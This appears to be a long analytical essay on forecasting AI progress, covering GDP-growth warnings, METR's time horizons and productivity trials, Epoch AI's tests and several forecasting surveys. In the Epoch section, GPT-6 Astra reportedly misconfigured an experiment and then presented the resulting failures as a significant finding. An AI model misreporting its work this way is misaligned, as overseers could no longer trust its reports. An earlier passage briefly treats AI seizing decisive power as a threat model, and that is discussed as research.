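Kokotajlo's historical evidence has held up least well. He pointed out that European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while world growth took off only around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, apparently Christiano, replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate, which doubles a population in 500 years, would have increased the world's population about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and 1000 AD. The usual estimates of the actual increase are nearer 50-fold.

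Kokotajlo replied that an observer would have recognised the new pattern only around 1700, after the point of no return had passed. But he conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth would probably accelerate there first. Another commenter suggested using the share prices of AI companies, which Kokotajlo considered significantly better than world GDP, though still not great.

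Christiano's main objection concerns the delays. Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay about a year later and reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy each generation and raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his position much.

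In support of Kokotajlo, Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring and may at first reduce output and employment. If so, growth could be flat or falling even after a technological revolution has begun.

Christiano and Kokotajlo agree that capabilities come before growth, but disagree about whether the economy can absorb one generation of AI before a much more dangerous one exists. Suppose the dangerous generation arrives five years after the first AI that could raise growth to 9%. If firms need one year to put the earlier AI to use, the rise in growth gives about four years' warning. If they need seven, growth rises two years after the dangerous AI arrives. Evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI therefore bears directly on the dispute, unlike another forecast of AGI's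 date.

Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that gaining decisive political or military power takes less capability, or less time, than transforming production. He gives plausible routes to such power but doesn't estimate their probability, and his argument is weaker if governments and rival AI systems can resist for long. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters' median gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, shorter than the four years they expect between AGI and 25% growth. The comparison is loose because the starting points differ, but it fits Kokotajlo's ordering better than Christiano's.

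I think the argument against using growth as an alarm for AI risk succeeds, because the alarm fails if even one of the plausible routes is quick. Growth questions can still be useful for forecasting living standards or tax revenue. The argument also leaves a practical problem, because nobody has written resolution criteria for a point of no return. Kokotajlo admitted that his preferred definition of takeoff, which includes warning shots and public awareness of risk, lacked precise criteria, but he argued that it was better to refine a definition of the right thing than to measure the wrong one precisely.

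### Weak incentives and thin forecasts

About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI, but only 114 have forecast the date of 30% growth, about 65 the lag and 28 the US employment share after AGI. The smaller groups' forecasts are inconsistent. The question on the date of 30% growth implies a 25% chance that it happens by December 2035. But in late 2024, the 37 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, a question about an economist's wager, gave it only about a 16% chance by 2043. On Manifold in 2025, the probability was 45% before 2043 in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* and 25% in the version with a 2035 deadline. Another Metaculus group's median forecast for the highest growth rate of the century is 11.3%, which conflicts with even odds of 30% growth by 2055.

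Some of these forecasts date from different months, but forecasters also have little incentive to reconcile them. Christiano's test resolves in 2050, the question about growth after human-level AI in 2100, and the question about the lag in 2200. A forecaster who spends a week modelling growth may not live to see the forecast scored, and forecasters don't get the regular feedback that improves forecasts of elections or inflation.

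Betting with real money doesn't solve the problem because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a bettor's capital stays tied up until a question resolves, and a wealthy participant can more easily manipulate a market with few traders. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 24 years if output has doubled, and a safe investment earns 4% a year. Even a trader certain of the doubling should pay no more than about 39 cents, so the price would look like serious doubt that output will double.

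Forecasters also lose no points for underestimating the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score them. This affects the Metaculus forecast, from 168 forecasters, of a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. Growth questions have the same problem if AI might cause a catastrophe before either doubling is complete. Forecasters have no scoring incentive to include those futures, even if they think them likely.

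Nearer deadlines help with most of this. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes Metaculus' labour project, which has forecasts for 2035 that don't depend on AGI arriving. Its forecasters expect the working week to fall from 38 hours to 34, and unemployment among young graduates of four-year colleges to rise from 6% to 12%. Metaculus can score these forecasts within a decade, apart from the usual delay in official statistics, but a rise in unemployment to 12% would not show how much of it AI had caused.

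## METR's time horizons and its trial of developer productivity

Unlike an unemployment rate, a randomised trial can show how much of a change AI caused. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, has run such trials on software developers. It also measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete without help, so its evidence on both capability and actual work comes from software development.

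In the first half of 2025, the evidence on AI's capabilities seemed to conflict with the evidence on its impact. The best AI models could complete about half of the software tasks that took skilled people nearly two hours, yet experienced developers took 19% longer to do their own work when METR let them use AI. METR now thinks newer tools probably speed developers up, but it has struggled to measure by how much, partly because many developers no longer want to work without them.

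### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of the 170 tasks. One of the easiest, picking out a shell script from four file names, took three seconds, while one of the harder ones, making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster, took eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

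They then ran each model about eight times on every task, scored each run automatically as a success or failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and those for 80% were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

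A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. A model with that horizon may have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

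The figures also apply mainly to software. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### The trend in time horizons

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The latest estimate is about 110 days (3.6 months), from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

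| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

METR needed the new tasks because models had nearly exhausted the old ones. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports that the old set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains, this left a 95% confidence interval for that model of 5.3 to 66 hours. (Her own median forecast for the end of 2026, made that January, had been 24 hours.)

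Calculating a growth rate from the last two rows of the table would be misleading, because the 12-hour figure is very uncertain and the 27-hour figure comes from different and harder tasks. The rise from 12 to 27 hours is little more than one doubling in about nine months, which would otherwise suggest a sharp slowdown.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias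 that remains untested.

All of the 27-hour tasks have answers that METR can check. Kinniment and colleagues find that, on these tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. Models do less well at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too, but a 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of how good they are at it.

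### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

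Listing the tasks before the coin toss matters. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, by writing longer code or encouraging people to split one change into three. Becker and colleagues instead compared the time it took to finish a task:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative *S* means AI saved time. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The simple ratio of average times gave a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty reduced the slowdown to 19%.

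| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The experts had read a detailed description of the study and were paid for accuracy, but the incentive was weak. Most could earn up to $50, and a forecast of the ratio that missed by 0.5 still earned $37.50. Weak incentives can't explain why the developers, who had done the work themselves, still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't poor judges of their tasks in general.

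The trial studied early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new developers took 4% less (−15% to +9%).

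Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out no effect. For the returning developers, the estimate moved from a 19% increase in task time to an 18% decrease. *Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of research on programming with AI, wrongly describes their estimate as "essentially unchanged". METR's wording may have caused the mistake, because METR reported the new result as "a speedup of -18%".

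METR considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the saving, and thinks the true figure is probably larger. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure a saving of zero.

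METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. During the work, one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they had trouble reporting how long either had taken.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall speed-up of about 6% in the data. The estimate rises to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour large benefits for the missing tasks and developers.

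Even that is far below what people report about themselves. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean a 67% time saving. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial had different participants, and value is not the same as speed, but METR's staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

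METR is considering several new designs. More people might comply if the experiments were shorter and paid better. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but those tasks would be less realistic than work they had chosen. Assigning AI by developer instead of by task would remove some of the task selection, but would make people even more reluctant to join.

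In November, METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that the speedup may be a factor of two. Outsiders can't check this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions.

### Why benchmark and field results differ

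Much of the apparent conflict in early 2025 arises because METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code, like a freelance contractor on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. If the same ratio held in the trial, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would be 6 to 22 minutes of an expert's time, while the developers' tasks took two hours on average. AI could therefore handle a task that takes a contractor two hours but be little help to an expert with a task that takes the expert that long.

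The trial data fit this explanation. Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to test such factors reliably. Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, they found some evidence for five, including familiarity, missing context and unreliable AI output. They found evidence against six, including the use of outdated models and developers dropping tasks, and the other ten remain unclear.

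Automatic scoring is another reason. Time-horizon tasks have clear instructions, and a program decides whether the AI has succeeded. When METR judged the AI's work as a whole instead, performance dropped substantially. SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects, has the same weakness. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Similarly, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the trial's projects often got the main function working but left out documentation or tests.

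The effects of strict quality standards and time spent checking are harder to separate, since the trial randomized neither. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

A capable model can still slow developers down if prompting and checking take too long or its output is often unusable. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, trying AI first adds *c* minutes of prompting and checking, and the output is usable with probability *p*. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so AI saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. With a 60-minute task, 20 minutes of overhead and a 50% success rate, the developer needs 50 minutes on average and saves 10. If reviewers reject half of the code that passes the tests, *p* falls to 25% and the average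 rises to 65 minutes. This treats rejected code as worthless, although developers can often repair it. A developer who overestimates *p* will keep using AI on tasks where it wastes time, and over-optimism is one of the five factors with some support in the trial.

In the trial, colleagues' reviews of the finished code took about as long with AI as without. This may not hold for larger teams. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had persisted as of May 2026, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster. The data are observational, so they can't show that AI caused these increases. If it did, a trial that timed only individual developers would miss them.

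More recent figures suggest that longer horizons haven't removed the difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data released by OpenAI and Google about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The size of that gap is doubtful, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from another index. Employees may also set impossible tasks, and if 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, these problems would have to account for a factor of more than 30 to close the gap.

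### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to reduce the difference by grading AI on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would expect a human colleague to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

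The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the missing requirements may be the hardest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and someone who didn't already know how to run the experiment might have believed it.

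In November Epoch tested newer models, including two that roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met an employee's standard on any task, although two Claude models met a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

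The 17-point difference is a rough measure of how the two models differ, because the tasks are so few and all come from one organisation. But it is a good reason not to use a capability index to predict how useful a model will be at a particular job. Even with Fable 5.2's 82%, someone at Epoch would still have to find and fix the remaining problems.

The average also excludes basic chart-making, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the score could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

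## The AI Digest yearly survey: benchmark scores beside company revenue

Benchmark scores and company revenues are known soon after the year ends, so forecasters can quickly learn whether they were wrong about capability, uptake or both. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran surveys on both subjects for 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent came close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue the AI companies reached.

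### The 2025 questions and results

The first survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most of them found it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

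Half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, but their dates may not be directly comparable with those in the AI Impacts survey, because Binksmith and colleagues' wording covers only *cognitive* tasks, not physical work. Epoch AI gives the same definition as the AI Impacts survey.

Five questions covered benchmarks related to AI research, four covered whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models, and two covered revenue and public concern.

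| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
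| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly too low |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes | Leaned the right way |
| Autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes | Leaned the right way |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | Too low |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Unresolved | None |
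| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

The combined FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it included two groups of forecasts that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was far too low, below even o3's reported score, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

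Some results also compare scores from different sets of tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven original tasks. For Cybench, AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. This would have lowered forecasts. Epoch AI thinks many respondents also overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high hacking scores.

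OpenAI's risk ratings measure capability, but they depend on the company's own reports. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its rating system and dropped persuasion, so the survey's question on persuasion could not be resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to be unresolvable too, but it later resolved "yes". Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

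### Why respondents underestimated revenue

AI Digest asked about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The survey covered only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because it is hard to separate the AI revenue of a company like Google or Microsoft from its other revenue.

Part of the error came from the starting figure. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, so the old figure can explain roughly two-fifths of the shortfall.

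The rest reflects unexpectedly fast growth. Many respondents extrapolated annual growth of two or three times, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Some may have forecast total revenue for 2025 by mistake, although this was clear for only two of the 33 who explained their answers. Seven forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a similar median forecast of $15.7 billion.

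Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70–87% for the benchmarks. The 47 ranges that missed the revenue figure are weaker evidence of overconfidence than 47 independent errors would be, because everyone faced the same surprise.

By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about AI. The figure counts answers about "advancement of computers/technology" in polls where Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment" instead, so the polls could miss some concern about AI.

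### Whether the same people were right about both

The published results don't show whether people who forecast the benchmarks well also forecast revenue well. AI Digest promised respondents to its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* that, apart from a leaderboard, it would share only summary statistics or anonymised data. Anonymised data could show this, but Epoch AI compared groups of respondents only on the benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

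Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, so people who gave a high forecast for one tended to give high forecasts for others. A correlation between forecasts gives little reason to expect the same people to be accurate about both benchmarks and revenue. Anyone close to the true revenue had to be far above the median forecast. If they were also above the median on the benchmarks, they would probably have been more accurate than the median on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

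Ajeya Cotra came third overall despite a large error on revenue. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimated revenue, expecting only about $17 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating AI's real-world usefulness.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts means AI is roughly on track to reach human level in 2030, the respondents' median date. But the benchmark results aren't evidence for 2030 over later dates when people who expected later dates forecast the results at least as well. Someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI.

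### Revenue as a measure of uptake

Revenue shows how much customers pay for AI, and payments can rise within months of a new capability. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents crossed an important threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the following quarter. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, reaching an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023.

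The timing is suggestive, but revenue can also grow because more customers discover what existing models can do. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. A year of rising revenue doesn't by itself show that capability rose that year.

Revenue also leaves out the value people get from free use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026, generative AI tools, most of them free or nearly free, gave US consumers $172 billion in annual value beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion the year before. The estimate covers only one country but far exceeds the $30.4 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning worldwide at the end of 2025.

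Revenue also does not measure what AI is worth to the buyer. A firm that spends $1,000 on AI might save $10,000 or nothing. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and people with that belief would have reason to keep paying. Price cuts can hide growth in use, because revenue stays the same if the price halves and use doubles.

Adding up AI companies' revenues can also count the same money twice. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant for $100 and pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it. Their combined revenue is $160, although the customer spent only $100. You and Bye cite an estimate that removes this double counting and puts the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. A total for just three model developers avoids most of the double counting, but it includes the $60 even if the start-up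 has no customers and paid with investors' money.

The companies also count revenue differently. When someone buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. Equal revenue figures can therefore represent different amounts of customer spending.

Revenue can't show whether productivity has risen, because a firm's spending on AI is a cost, and its productivity rises only if it produces more with the resources it uses. But if AI revenue grew large enough, it would have to show up in economic statistics. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't think this is a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that within that time, either revenue growth will slow or AI will dramatically change the economy.

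### How the 2026 questions stand

The 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift. Its questions resolve on year-end figures. Cotra's forecasts from January and the odds on matching prediction markets give some idea of what people expected, though they are not the survey's medians.

Capability has grown slightly faster than Cotra expected. Her median for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169, up from 154 in January, but Epoch AI reported a record of 174 in its newsletter of 11 November. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* considered a score between 170 and 175 most likely.

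Another question is how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* gave about a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, but the survey has its own method of calculation. Whoever settles the question must also decide whether METR's new tasks are comparable in difficulty to the old ones.

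Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. By August, with four months left, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion, although You and Bye caution that growth may have slowed during the year.

The companies also seem to have expected less. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic four times or less. Applied to their revenue rates at the end of 2025, those growth rates imply a total of at most about $82 billion. This comparison is rough because the budgets may refer to revenue over the whole year.

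The organisers will measure public opinion by subtracting the percentage of Americans who think AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits from the percentage who think the opposite. The result was −11 points in the last YouGov poll before the survey. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* put the chance of another negative result at about 86%.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

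In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, but his examples cover three different kinds of question.

| Type | Item | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
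| Capability | Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Capability | Solving a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Uptake | Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Uptake | OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
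| Impact | GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off, with a median date nearly 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. The uptake forecasts were also too low, but by less.

Company leaders were the main exception to Todd's conclusion. He found them slightly too optimistic, and suggests that a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. He doesn't apply this rule separately to capability and uptake, so it doesn't show whether leaders were better at forecasting their models' capabilities or their sales.

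A forecast can overestimate the pace of AI progress and still underestimate revenue, as *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, did. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Yet the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The AI Digest results don't fit Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting more than six months after the survey closed, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey respondents expected more progress than occurred.

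Todd's assessment of his own record deserves some caution because he chose which forecasts to include. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his stated ranges and two, both on benchmarks, as much too slow. Two of the three successes, on time horizons and revenue, were forecasts for the end of 2026, which was still two months away. He acknowledges that his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

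Forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment over 18 months, but this was easy to predict, because both people who thought AI was useless and people who expected it to transform the economy in the 2030s would have said the same.

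## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: capability, adoption and impact questions over time

Forecasts for 2030 and 2040 should distinguish AI sceptics from enthusiasts better than forecasts for the next 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting forecasts for those later dates since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute surveys the same people about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years, so it can check whether those who are right about the near future have distinctive views about later decades.

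Early results suggest that AI's capabilities have grown much faster than the median expert expected. There is less evidence about adoption. The first question the panel answered twice was about impact. The institute's first report presented forecasts of panellists' future opinions as probabilities of different AI futures, which shows how much wording matters.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and reports its first three surveys, or waves. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid its respondents only for taking part.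 The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The experts who agreed to join differed from the group the institute wanted to represent. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target group. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the target group. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as interest in AI forecasts.

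Differences between the four professions were small and rarely statistically significant. Computer scientists and economists gave similar answers when they forecast the same precisely defined quantities, even though they often seem to disagree about AI in public. This fits the suggestion by Sarma and colleagues that some of the public disagreement comes from forecasting different things.

### Capability, uptake and impact questions

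The Forecasting Research Institute sorts its questions into five categories: inputs, capabilities, adoption, impacts and scenarios. Three of these match the capability, uptake and impact questions described earlier. Inputs are resources that go into AI, such as investment and electricity, and scenarios combine many outcomes in one description. The table gives examples from the first three waves and from Wave 4, which the institute ran in late 2025 and reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

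| Type | What panellists forecast | Starting point | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "the highest percentage accuracy achieved by an AI model on FrontierMath" | 19% | 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 |
| Capability | Whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem | None | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
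| Uptake | Share of US work hours "assisted by generative AI" | 2%, later revised to 4.1% | 18% by the end of 2030 |
| Uptake | Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% | 7% in 2027, 20% in 2030 |
| Uptake | Share of US adults using AI for companionship at least daily | 6% | 15% by 2030, 30% by 2040 |
| Impact | "percent change in the number of jobs" in white-collar occupations from January 2025 | Recent trend implies +6.8% by 2030 | +2% by the end of 2030 |
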